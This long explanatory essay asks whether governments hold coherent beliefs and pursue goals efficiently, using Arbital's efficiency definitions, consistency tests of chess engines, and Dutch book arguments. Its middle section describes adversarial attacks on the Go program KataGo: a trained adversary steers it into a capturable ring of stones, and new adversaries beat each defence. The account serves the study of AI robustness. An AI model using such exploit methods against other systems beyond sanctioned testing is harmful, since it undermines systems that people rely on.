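# Do governments hold coherent beliefs? Official belief, group agency and instrumental efficiency

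## What it means to say that a government believes something

People routinely say that governments believe, fear and want things. A newspaper reports that Tokyo fears a recession, and a historian writes that London believed it could hold Singapore. Yet a government consists of thousands or millions of people, working in departments, courts and legislatures that often disagree, so it is not obvious who or what holds the belief. Philosophers ask whether an organised group can have beliefs and goals of its own. Political scientists ask when it helps to model a state as one decision-maker, and economists and logicians study whether a group can combine its members' judgments into one consistent set. The question also matters in practice, because anyone who predicts what a state will do from what it believes and wants assumes that those beliefs and wants are orderly enough to support the prediction.

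### A quarrel over the word "knows"

In March 2025 the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had been the top adviser on AI in the Biden White House. The episode, The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can beat humans at almost any cognitive task. Somebody linked to it on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and the resulting thread, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, turned into an argument about the title. (The person who posted the link later edited the heading to make clear that it was not an endorsement.)

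One commenter answered that the government "hasn't a clue". The commenter argued that AI companies were openly promising to upend the balance of power, and that a government that grasped this would have nationalised them or banned the work. Another commenter thought the question badly formed because the government was "too large, diffuse, and incoherent of a collective entity" to know much beyond a few headlines on most topics. In this commenter's view, some individuals, teams and perhaps whole agencies inside it understood AI, while others would not know where to start.

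In reply, one commenter argued the opposite, that governments are conscious, and labelled the view controversial. On this view, governments perceive events, filter them for relevance, remember them, respond in ways that show an intention to pursue goals, and model other countries as pursuing goals too, often through representatives who do not share the beliefs they communicate. Another commenter proposed that a government knows a thing once it turns its full attention on it. One response was that governments have turned their full attention on many things and botched them for decades, including the US ban on supersonic flight. Somebody objected that governments do solve such problems, but slowly, since a single governmental "thought" takes perhaps a day.

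A blunter objection is that states "believe all kinds of wacky stuff", so they lack the consistency of a chess engine and nobody should treat them as efficient pursuers of a goal. "Efficient" here is a technical term from Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to an observer who cannot predict the direction of its errors, and instrumentally efficient relative to an observer who cannot think of a strategy that serves its goals better. The objection is aimed at people who put states in the same class as very capable machines, such as the economist Glen Weyl. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), Weyl says that "Superintelligence is already all around us" and gives corporations and democracies as examples.

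### Three readings of one sentence

The commenters disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. "The government believes X" has at least three readings:

1. Most of the relevant officials think X.
2. X is the official position: a public body has stated X on the record through its authorised procedure.
3. X is an operative assumption: the government's actions and spending presuppose X, whatever it says.

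Suppose a town's main road has a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, and the council has adopted a road plan that gives the typical speed of traffic as 30. Most of the people who deal with the road (the engineers, the police, the councillors) would privately put the figure at 35. The yellow phase of the traffic lights lasts 3.9 seconds. Engineers commonly set the yellow to the time a car needs to travel its own stopping distance without slowing down. If the driver takes one second to react and brakes at 10 feet per second per second, that time is 3.2 seconds at 30 miles an hour and 3.9 seconds at 40, so the lights suit traffic at 40. Perhaps a contractor copied the setting from a faster road years ago. A visitor who wants to know what the town believes will get 30 from the road plan, 35 from talking to the police and 40 from timing the lights, though there may be nobody in the town who believes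 the typical speed is 40.

Officials can adopt a position they privately doubt without anyone lying. *Goal-oriented Dialog as a Collaborative Subordinated Activity involving Collective Acceptance* (2008), a paper on how speakers cooperate in conversation, describes "collective acceptance" as what members of a group adopt to carry out a shared task, even where it conflicts with their own beliefs. For example, ministers who lost the argument over a growth forecast still use the winning figure, because a budget needs one figure. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (2026), a formal framework for modelling strategic scenarios, has notation for a similar distinction. A modeller can derive a coalition's attitude from its members' attitudes, or can write Com_X p to stipulate that coalition X has a basic commitment to the proposition p. Com_X p implies nothing about the members unless the modeller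 adds a postulate connecting the two. An official position resembles the basic commitment, while "most officials think so" describes a derived attitude.

The commenter in the LessWrong quarrel who pointed to individuals and teams had the opinions of officials in mind. There is some testimony about those opinions, and it is mixed. *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* quotes Buchanan as saying that the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming" after it left office, though he is one well-placed adviser describing one team. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports the view of an unnamed policy adviser in June 2025 that Congress, with some important exceptions, did not seem to believe the AI companies when they said they were working on superintelligence.

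Inferring a government's beliefs from its conduct is harder than it looks. The commenter who wrote that the government "hasn't a clue" saw inaction and inferred ignorance. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* looks at the same two administrations and describes a "chief enabler", ready to use investment, executive authority and regulatory inaction to push American firms ahead in the race to AGI. On that account, the failure to regulate is a tool of policy rather than evidence of ignorance. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raises a third possibility, that policymakers who talk of winning a race have only better chatbots in mind. All three accounts fit the conduct reasonably well.

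The readings diverged again in the autumn of 2026. In September President Trump called recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax" (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”*, 2026). Later that month the vice president favored working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Days later Trump announced a task force led by the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). According to Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, its mandate was to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". So the president had made a public statement, senior officials disagreed among themselves, and the policy of cooperation was compatible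 both with the assumption that the risks are imaginary and with the assumption that they are real but the companies will manage them better than a regulator would.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". Nine days later Scribner (2026), in *Trump*, reported that the president was calling anyone who said "AI" the enemy while the White House still used the term. This was probably not an inconsistency, though it looks like the plainest one from those weeks. A rule about vocabulary is an instruction, and staff who ignore it are disobedient or forgetful without contradicting any belief about the world.

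### Belief, coherence and goals

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's 1984 account of belief suits organisations unusually well because it mentions only action. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) sets it out while asking whether software agents built on language models can have beliefs. An agent believes X if it is inclined to act in ways that would generally get it what it wants if X and its other beliefs were true. It desires X if it is inclined to act in ways that would generally bring X about if its beliefs were true. Each definition depends on the other, so an observer can infer beliefs and desires from conduct only as a pair. A yellow light of 3.9 seconds fits a belief that traffic travels at 40 mph, but it fits equally well a belief that traffic travels at 30 mph combined with a strong wish to avoid crashes. A government's actions therefore rarely show what it assumes, unless the observer already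 has a good idea of what it wants.

Some philosophers think belief requires more than dispositions to behave. They add dispositions to have other mental states or conscious experiences. If belief requires consciousness, a government can believe something only if it is conscious. On Stalnaker's account, a government can have beliefs without being conscious, and the LessWrong commenter who declared governments conscious made a stronger claim than the argument required.

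Belief also differs from storing information. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes them by the standard of correctness, since a belief is correct only if it is true, whereas it is not a mistake to imagine something false. A ministry's archive may contain an accurate warning that nobody has read, and its planners may write a detailed scenario for an invasion that nobody expects. Neither document shows that the ministry believes what it says. Knowledge requires more than belief, since nobody can know what is false, and philosophers disagree about what else it requires. Part of the dispute over Klein's title was therefore about AGI rather than governments. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that AGI would matter a great deal when it came, but objected that Klein was too certain it was imminent. If Marcus is right about the timing, the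 government did not know that AGI was a couple of years away, however firmly its advisers believed it.

Beliefs come in degrees, usually written as probabilities between 0 and 1. The "hasn't a clue" commenter was very sceptical that AGI was close, but thought that anyone who gave superintelligence by 2028 less than a 10% chance was poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities would not match how often events occur. The commenter added that a 10% chance was "risk enough" to justify drastic action. A government could assign the same 10% and still do nothing, because it cares less about the danger or because no office has the authority to act, so its inaction is weaker evidence of ignorance.

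Beliefs, probabilities or preferences are coherent when they do not contradict one another. A ministry has incoherent beliefs if it holds both that a dam is sound and that it is not. It has incoherent probabilities if it puts the chance of a recession next year at 70% and the chance of no recession at 50%, because the two must add up to 100%. It has incoherent preferences if it ranks rail above road, road above buses, and buses above rail. Coherence can be tested without checking the facts, and a coherent set of beliefs can be entirely false.

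A government can have conflicting goals without having contradictory beliefs. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, which describes a formal language for programming software agents, makes the consistency of an agent's beliefs an axiom, but it allows an agent to have the goal φ and the goal ψ without having the single goal "φ and ψ". A government that wants cheap housing for buyers and rising prices for owners has a political problem, but it has a contradictory belief only if it also thinks it can deliver both for the same houses at the same time.

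Finally, goal-directedness is the tendency of a system to adjust its behaviour to circumstances so that it keeps producing the same outcome. A thermostat is goal-directed to a small degree, and a tax authority to a much greater one. When accountants find a loophole, the authority closes it, and when they find another, it closes that too. A goal-directed body can still fall well short of efficiency, since the authority may be slow and clumsy, and an outsider may see a better way to raise the money.

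### Four claims inside one objection

Someone who says that states believe wacky stuff and so cannot pursue goals efficiently is relying on some or all of four claims:

1. Some of a government's beliefs are false.
2. Some of its beliefs contradict one another.
3. There is no single believer for the beliefs to belong to.
4. The government chooses worse than an observer could.

False beliefs need not contradict one another. If traffic in the town really does 38, but the road plan, the accident forecast and the design of the school crossing are all based on a speed of 30, then all three are wrong but consistent with one another. When two beliefs do contradict each other, at least one must be false. A long list of official errors is therefore not evidence of inconsistency unless it includes two beliefs that cannot both be true. One commenter in the LessWrong thread remarked that Vice President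 Vance seemed to believe both that AI will be extremely powerful and that it needs no safety measures, and wondered whether Vance cared about having a consistent picture of the world. Those beliefs may well be mistaken, but they conflict only if extremely powerful technologies need safety measures, which accelerationists deny.

Contradiction does not rule out a believer either, since people constantly contradict themselves and each remains one person. A commenter in the thread mentioned officials who hold two posts with conflicting duties, approve a measure in one capacity and then veto it in the other. To infer from contradictions that there is no believer, one needs a premise about how much contradiction an agent can contain. The axiom in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* would set the limit at zero, which is reasonable for designing software but would disqualify every human being.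 It is also hard to claim both that a government contradicts itself and that there is no believer, because self-contradiction requires a single believer. If the police report gives the town's traffic speed as 36 and the council's plan gives it as 30, that is self-contradiction only if one believer holds both figures. Otherwise, two bodies disagree.

It also doesn't follow that a government with no single believer will choose poorly. The town's engineers, police and councillors may share no view of the traffic, and the road may still be as safe as anybody could make it, because each of them does a separate job competently and the yellow light happens to err on the long side. An absolute ruler with one mind and full control can choose terribly. The inference needs some reason to think that good choices require one mind to survey them.

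A government's choices depend on its operative assumptions, which can differ from its official positions. The most natural form of the objection skips the middle claims and argues directly from false beliefs to bad choices, but it relies on the ambiguity of "believe". The odd beliefs that people attribute to states are mostly official positions, because those are on the public record. The council's false figure of 30 does no harm at the junction as long as the lights suit faster traffic, though it may do harm at the school crossing, where the designer relied on it. Whether an odd official belief makes a government less effective depends on who acts on it, which has to be checked case by case. Bad choices can also come from true beliefs. The commenter who complained about the supersonic ban said that it left no reason to research quieter sonic booms, and legislators could have produced that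 result while believing nothing false about aircraft noise.

A choice is also inefficient only if it serves the chooser's own goals badly. A critic who calls a government's choices inefficient must therefore say what the government wants, and will find that hard while denying that it has beliefs. Such a critic can still call the policies bad by the public's goals or by the critic's own, but a government could fail both tests while pursuing its own goals with great skill.

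## Efficiency relative to an observer, and the chess engine as the model case

Anyone who objects that states lack the consistency of a chess engine assumes that engines are consistent, and probably also that this is why they play well. Researchers have tested both assumptions on chess and Go engines. The two kinds of efficiency need exact definitions before these results can be applied to governments.

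### The definitions in symbols

Let x be some quantity in a domain, such as next year's growth rate, and let a be the agent's estimate of it. Let K stand for everything the observer knows, including the estimate itself. In symbols, Arbital's definition of epistemic efficiency amounts to the condition that, for every such quantity,

E[a − x | K] = 0

Here E[… | K] is the observer's expected value, the average of the possible errors weighted by the probability the observer gives to each. The agent may be badly wrong, but the observer has no reason to expect its estimate to be too high rather than too low. For example, a superintelligence may not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but a human has no reason to expect it to overestimate the number by 10%, because the superintelligence could use any reasoning that revealed the overestimate to the human and correct its own estimate.

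Efficiency depends on K, the observer's knowledge. Suppose a weather service forecasts 12 degrees every day for a city where the yearly average is 12. Its errors cancel out over the year, but the service is inefficient relative to anyone with a calendar, who knows that the January forecasts are too high.

Instrumental efficiency requires a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it serves the agent's goals. Let s* be the strategy that the agent chooses, and let S be the set of strategies that the observer can think of within the domain. The agent is instrumentally efficient relative to the observer if

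E[U(s*) | K] ≥ E[U(s) | K] for every s in S

K includes the fact that the agent chose s*, which is sometimes the best evidence the observer has that s* is any good.

Both definitions are relative to an observer and a domain. Arbital's entry advises an ordinary player to treat a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient, but allows that an International Grandmaster with hours to think might find a better move. The program's efficiency at chess also doesn't imply that it is efficient at anything else. So we can't say whether a government is efficient without specifying the observer and the domain. A finance ministry might forecast tax receipts better than any newspaper reader could, but still be inefficient relative to a specialist who has noticed that its forecasts run high before elections.

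The most familiar example of epistemic efficiency is the price of a heavily traded share. Traders who can tell that a share will rise 10% next month buy it now, which pushes the price up until the opportunity is gone. Share prices are often wrong, and sometimes they crash, but hardly anyone can reliably say in advance whether they are too high or too low. People are therefore right to be sceptical of an uncle who boasts of having predicted the rise of General Motors, and Arbital's entry recommends at least as much scepticism towards a human who proposes to improve on an efficient agent's estimates. A good track record doesn't always show that someone has found a mistake in the prices. Someone who makes steady money by selling options (contracts that can oblige the seller to pay out heavily when prices move sharply) probably hasn't, and may one day lose all the gains at once.

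The comparison with markets covers only estimates, because a share price doesn't choose between courses of action. Nobody knows how to get a stock market to design a nuclear reactor so well that no engineer could suggest an improvement. A chess program chooses moves, which is why it is the usual example of instrumental efficiency.

### How an engine arrives at a move

A chess engine scores positions and looks ahead. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Accuracy* that a score of +100 means one side, conventionally White, is about a pawn better off. Current versions of Stockfish use a small neural network to produce the score.

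The score of a single position is a poor guide by itself, because a queen that looks safe may be lost two moves later. Stockfish therefore searches the positions that could follow. Suppose White has two candidate moves. After the first, Black has two replies, which lead to positions with scores of +50 and +30. Black will pick the one that is worse for White, so the move is worth +30. After the second, the engine finds a reply that leads to −20. It can stop there, because Black can already hold White to −20, so the second move cannot be as good as the first. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, saves a great deal of work, so the engine can look further ahead in the same time. Chess programmers measure this depth in plies, where one ply is a single turn by one player.

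Another chess engine, Leela Chess Zero, works differently, as does KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Each has a neural network with one output that proposes promising moves and another that estimates who will win. During a game, KataGo searches by building a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. It mostly explores the lines that look best so far, and it revises its estimates for earlier positions as it explores later ones. The network learns from games that KataGo plays against itself. Training adjusts the network so that its proposals match the moves the search favoured and its estimates match the results of the games (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*).

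An engine's evaluation of a position is the nearest thing it has to a belief about that position. Leela's evaluation runs from −1 (a certain loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). An engine's beliefs are much easier to identify than a government's, because its designers gave it the aim of winning. An observer therefore knows the aim in advance and can read the evaluation on the screen.

### Why a baffling move should worry the opponent

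A chess player can usually take a knight that a beginner has left open to capture, but should look for a trap if an engine leaves one there. If an ordinary player thinks of a move that seems better than the engine's, the player's move probably has a hidden flaw or the engine's has a hidden merit. The engine may have blundered in a way the player can see, but this is too rare to count on.

The reasoning is ordinary probability. Suppose that in every 1,000 moves, an engine makes one mistake that a club player could recognise and 50 strong moves that look like mistakes to a club player. When one of its moves looks wrong to that player, the odds are 50 to 1 that it is strong. Now suppose that a beginner makes 200 such mistakes in 1,000 moves and plays 10 strong moves that look wrong. The odds are then 20 to 1 that a wrong-looking move is a mistake. The same move can therefore be evidence of strength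 or of a mistake, depending on what the observer knows about the player.

Top professionals reason in this way about Go programs. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo. Shin lost the first game after KataGo's third move, which Shin told reporters was a complete surprise and wiped out all the preparation, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in a Guangzhou newspaper. The paper's account of the next game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), reports that when the program starts a fight or leaves one of its own vulnerable groups of stones undefended, human opponents feel almost sure that it has a follow-up ready, and the best of them mostly avoid fighting it. Shin won the series 2–1 by playing cautiously, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), but received a two-stone handicap in each game, and KataGo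 had only 20 seconds per move.

People who treat states as efficient agents assume that a foreign government's odd decision serves some purpose they have not yet worked out. This inference is sound for a chess engine because the engine has a long record of being right when its opponents are puzzled. If a government has no comparable record, its puzzling policy may just be a bad one.

### How consistent the engines are

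Nobody can say what the correct evaluation of a complicated chess position is, because the engines play far better than the people who would have to check them. But an observer can still catch an engine contradicting itself. If two positions must have the same value under the rules of chess and the engine gives them different values, at least one of its evaluations is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this idea to test Leela in four ways:

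- They rotated or reflected the board in positions without pawns or castling, where orientation makes no difference.
- They swapped the two players' pieces and turns, so that White stood exactly where Black had stood.
- They played a forced move, meaning the only legal move in the position, which cannot change who is winning.
- They played the move that Leela itself recommended, which should leave its evaluation about the same, since that evaluation already assumes best play by both sides.

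The table gives the share of positions in which the evaluations differed by more than each amount. On Leela's scale, a difference of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points of expected score, with a draw counted as half a win.

| Check | Positions tested | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
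| Forced move played | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Players swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

So large contradictions were rare. The rotation figures also make Leela look worse than it would in an ordinary game, because Fluri and colleagues generated those positions artificially and recorded the largest disagreement among several versions of each board. Still, 0.09% of 200,000 is about 180 positions in which a beginner could have told that a superhuman engine was badly wrong. Some of the errors would have lost it games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Once Black had made the move, Leela put the chance at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

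Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. When Fluri and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to look for the positions most likely to cause failures, instead of drawing positions at random, they found up to nine times as many serious failures. Stockfish was consistent on average but also had some failures on every kind of check.

Later work on Stockfish makes the contradictions look less serious. In 2023 Méndez and colleagues reported many inconsistencies in the engine's evaluations of equivalent positions. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* and got the same results. But they noticed that the original study had stopped the search at 10 plies, or five moves by each side, and that many of its positions were random arrangements, endgames or checkmate puzzles.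 Four titled players they interviewed all considered 10 plies too few for any purpose.

Deeper search alone did not remove the contradictions from the original set of positions, and for some checks it produced more. The results improved greatly when Martin and colleagues both searched to 20 plies and took their positions from real games. On 21,000 such positions, one of the symmetry checks revealed almost no disagreements larger than 30 centipawns. They then let the engine search a sample of 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every one the contradictions stopped beyond some depth.

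Contradictions can appear and disappear as the search approaches that depth. In a position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish at 20 plies put White ahead by 0.66 of a pawn. With the colours swapped, it put Black ahead by 2.17 pawns, though the answer should have been 0.66 again. The two evaluations agreed closely enough to pass the test at both 19 and 21 plies.

Martin and colleagues traced most of the discrepancies to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Turning the board around changes that order, which affects the lines the engine explores early, so an unfinished search can give a different answer. When they changed the program to list the moves for both boards in matching order, most of the discrepancies disappeared. They concluded that the engine has no bug, since any search that stops before examining everything will depend somewhat on where it began.

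### Whether playing strength depends on consistency

Consistency is not enough to make an engine strong. An engine that scored every position as exactly 0 would pass all four of the checks that Leela failed, but it would play terribly because its scores would not distinguish better moves from worse ones.

It is harder to say whether a strong engine needs consistency. An engine whose evaluations were all correct would be perfectly consistent, because equivalent positions have the same true value. Consistency should therefore improve as evaluations become more accurate, and the extra search that made Leela stronger did also make it more consistent. Hu and colleagues found something similar when they asked six language models from 2025 to evaluate chess positions. None of the six could handle rotated boards. On the other four transformations, the more accurate models were also more stable, except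 that the order of the top two was reversed. But Fluri and colleagues found that, among engines of different designs, the stronger ones were not necessarily more consistent.

The most likely explanation is that consistency is mostly a by-product of being right. To choose well, an engine has to put the available moves in roughly the right order. If it overrates all of them by the same amount, it makes the same choice. Leela also never meets a position and its mirror image on the same turn, so a disagreement between the two evaluations rarely affects its play. A bookmaker who could make Leela bet on both boards would profit from the disagreement (philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book), but a chess opponent can't do this. An inconsistency makes an engine lose a game only when it affects how the engine compares the available moves, as it did with the rook move that allowed checkmate.

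If a chess engine can occasionally contradict itself and still be superhuman, then a few contradictions in a government's beliefs don't show that it pursues its goals badly. To show that, a critic has to find contradictory beliefs that bear on the same decision, or at least ones that someone else can exploit.

### An opponent who looks for the errors

The attack on KataGo is an example of exploitation. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

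The adversary then won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was searching enough to be much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by leading it to form a large ring of connected stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. For most of such a game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99%, and often the estimate drops sharply only one move before the capture.

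One of the researchers, a strong amateur Go player, learned the trick from the game records and, playing online without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. A human professional with that head start would beat practically any opponent.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which the trick was already under way. This worked well against the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo, using a slightly different ring.

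Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own on later versions of KataGo. By May 2024 KataGo had practised on many more such positions, yet a new adversary still won 56% of games against it at a high level of search. For the second defence, they trained KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat the final defender in 81% of games at a modest level of search, but in only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. Finally, they built a Go program around a different kind of neural network, in case the old kind was the cause of the weakness, and it lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary. Defending against any one known attack was easy, but each time it was possible to find another,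 usually a variation on the ring that a human would have handled easily.

The weakness still seems to be there. In August 2026 Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that a human can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be a hopeless player and making chaotic moves until the program wears down. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports him saying this works even when the human gives the program a nine-stone head start. A month earlier, the best player in the world had needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo by playing normally.

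By the definitions above, KataGo is inefficient relative to an amateur who knows about the rings. When a ring is in danger, the amateur can predict that KataGo will overrate its chances, and can see that saving the ring is better than the move KataGo makes. For most of normal play, the same amateur would be foolish to second-guess the program. But the amateur should also stop assuming that every group KataGo neglects is a trap, because neglecting a ring in danger is a real mistake.

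The blind spot went unnoticed for years, although many professionals trained with KataGo every day, and it did the program almost no harm until somebody looked for it. A government's mistaken beliefs may likewise do little harm while events stay within the range it is used to, but a great deal once a hostile state or a tax lawyer has reason to search for them.

### A goal from outside

A chess engine's lapses are easy to describe as lapses because everyone knows the engine is meant to win. The rules define checkmate, and the programmers made winning the target before the engine played the move in question. An observer who thinks of a better move can test it against a standard that neither of them chose for the occasion.

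Even a small change in the goal changes what counts as a mistake. 羊城晚报 contrasts KataGo with AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke in 2017. AlphaGo's designers built it to maximise its chance of winning, so once it was ahead it played safely and did not try to extend its lead. KataGo also estimates the margin of victory and tries to increase it. A spectator who believed that AlphaGo was trying to win by as many points as possible could have found moves that seemed better in many of its games. The spectator might have been right that those moves would gain points, but would have been wrong to count AlphaGo's own moves as mistakes, because its goal was only to win.

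For a state, nobody has written U down in advance. Suppose the town council from the earlier example is choosing between three settings for its traffic lights:

| Setting | Crashes a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 seconds |
| B | 3 | 30 seconds |
| C | 3 | 45 seconds |

If the council picks C, an observer can call the choice inefficient without knowing much about what the council wants, because A is better on both measures. But if the council picks A, an observer who prefers B has no grounds for calling A inefficient until somebody decides how many seconds of everyone's time a crash is worth. The councillors may agree about every fact in the table and still disagree about this tradeoff. After an election, the majority may value things differently, so a setting that served the old council's goals well may serve the new council's goals badly.

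An observer who infers the goal from the choice can make any government look efficient. If the council picks C, the observer can suppose that it wanted to annoy motorists and that C was an excellent way to do so. Any strategy maximises some utility function, such as the one that assigns 1 to that strategy and 0 to everything else. The definition of instrumental efficiency therefore has content only when the observer fixes U before judging the choice. Even for a company, whose future profits are an obvious candidate for U, Arbital's entry states a utility function before considering whether an outsider could improve on the company's decisions.

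The condition for epistemic efficiency does not depend on U. If a finance ministry forecasts growth of 2% every year and growth keeps coming in at 1%, observers can predict the direction of its next error regardless of what the government wants. But the error may be only in the official position, since the officials who set the figure may have known it was too high.

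## False beliefs, contradictory beliefs and what each costs

Under Stalin, the Soviet state held false but consistent beliefs about biology and contradictory beliefs about physics, and it did much better in physics. The economist Bryan Caplan describes both cases in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. Stalin officially backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and thousands of geneticists and plant biologists lost their jobs. Lysenko's doctrine was false, but it fitted the state's other beliefs. Marxist philosophers condemned genetics as a bourgeois invention, and officials could blame failed harvests on saboteurs, as they routinely did with other economic failures.

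Marxist philosophers objected that relativity and quantum mechanics conflicted with Lenin's materialism, which was official doctrine. But the Soviet atomic bomb project relied on both theories. Lavrentiy Beria, the project's political head, asked its chief scientist whether the theories were anti-materialist. The scientist replied that if the state rejected them, it would have to reject the bomb too. A conference that would have started a purge of physicists never took place.

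If the philosophers were right about the conflict, the state's official position contradicted its operative assumption. But the operative assumption was true, and the Soviet Union successfully tested a bomb in 1949. Lysenko's biology was coherent, but it still damaged Soviet farming and helped to cause the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. By contrast, a government that holds both a claim and its exact denial must have at least one true belief, and with luck the people doing the work rely on that one.

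### Two flood forecasts and a bookmaker

A government whose ministries hold contradictory probabilities can lose money whichever ministry is right. Suppose the environment ministry puts the chance of a flood next year at 0.3, and the housing ministry puts it at 0.1. Each will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the flood comes, at a price that matches its own estimate. An outsider can buy a ticket from the housing ministry for $0.10 and sell it to the environment ministry for $0.30, so the government loses $0.20 whether or not the flood comes.

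| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Environment ministry | +$0.70 | −$0.30 |
| Housing ministry | −$0.90 | +$0.10 |
| Outsider | +$0.20 | +$0.20 |

The outsider gains $0.20 per ticket whatever happens, without knowing anything about rivers. An insurer could do the same in practice by selling flood cover to the environment ministry and reinsuring the risk with a state fund that bases its premiums on the housing ministry's figure.

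The same trick works on a single ministry, such as the one described earlier that gave a recession a 70% chance and no recession a 50% chance. It will pay $0.70 for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a recession and $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if there isn't, so it spends $1.20 to get back exactly $1. More generally, if someone's betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. The rules require that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, that a certainty gets 1, and that the probabilities of incompatible events add up. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955. If the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices can guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing.

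The obvious objection is that nobody has to bet. Christensen (1996) describes the common complaint that no clever bookmaker knows people's degrees of belief and can force them to wager. A clumsy bookmaker might also place all the bets the wrong way round, and then the incoherent person would be certain to win. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz answers by imagining someone with the same degrees of belief who cares only about money and does meet the bookmaker. This person is sure to lose money. Their goals and way of deciding are not at fault, so their beliefs must be, and the cautious person who never bets has the same beliefs.

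This answer works well for the ministry that contradicts itself about the recession, but not for the two ministries that disagree about the flood. Each of those has coherent probabilities and its own budget, and each thinks it got a fair price. A bookmaker can profit in the same way from two strangers who disagree about a horse, and nobody would call either of them irrational. The $0.20 is a loss to someone only if the ministries share their money. In a sense they do, since taxpayers fund both, but a married couple can share a bank account and still disagree about a horse. So the Dutch book gives taxpayers a reason to want the ministries to agree on a figure, but it doesn't show that anyone holds contradictory beliefs.

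### Accuracy instead of money

The statistician Bruno de Finetti and the philosopher James M. Joyce developed versions of another argument for coherence, based on accuracy rather than bets. Each probability gets a penalty equal to the square of its distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. If the recession comes, the incoherent ministry's penalty is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.34. If it doesn't, the penalty is 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74. Had the ministry given 60% to a recession and 40% to no recession, its penalties would have been 0.32 and 0.72. The coherent pair is more accurate either way, and the ministry could have worked this out without knowing anything about the economy.

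The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the general theorem, which covers this penalty and many others. Every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever turns out to be true, and no coherent set has such an alternative.

The argument for coherence depends on the choice of penalty, though. The philosopher Ben Levinstein points out that the importance of a belief can depend on what happens. A ministry's estimate of how many rescue boats it has matters a lot if the river floods but hardly at all otherwise. If the penalties vary accordingly, the argument fails.

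Like the Dutch book argument, this argument assumes a single believer. If both ministries assigned the flood a probability of 0.2, their combined penalty would fall from 1.30 to 1.28 if the flood came and from 0.10 to 0.08 if it didn't. But the environment ministry's penalty would rise from 0.49 to 0.64 in a flood, so it has no reason to accept the change unless it cares about the accuracy of the government as a whole.

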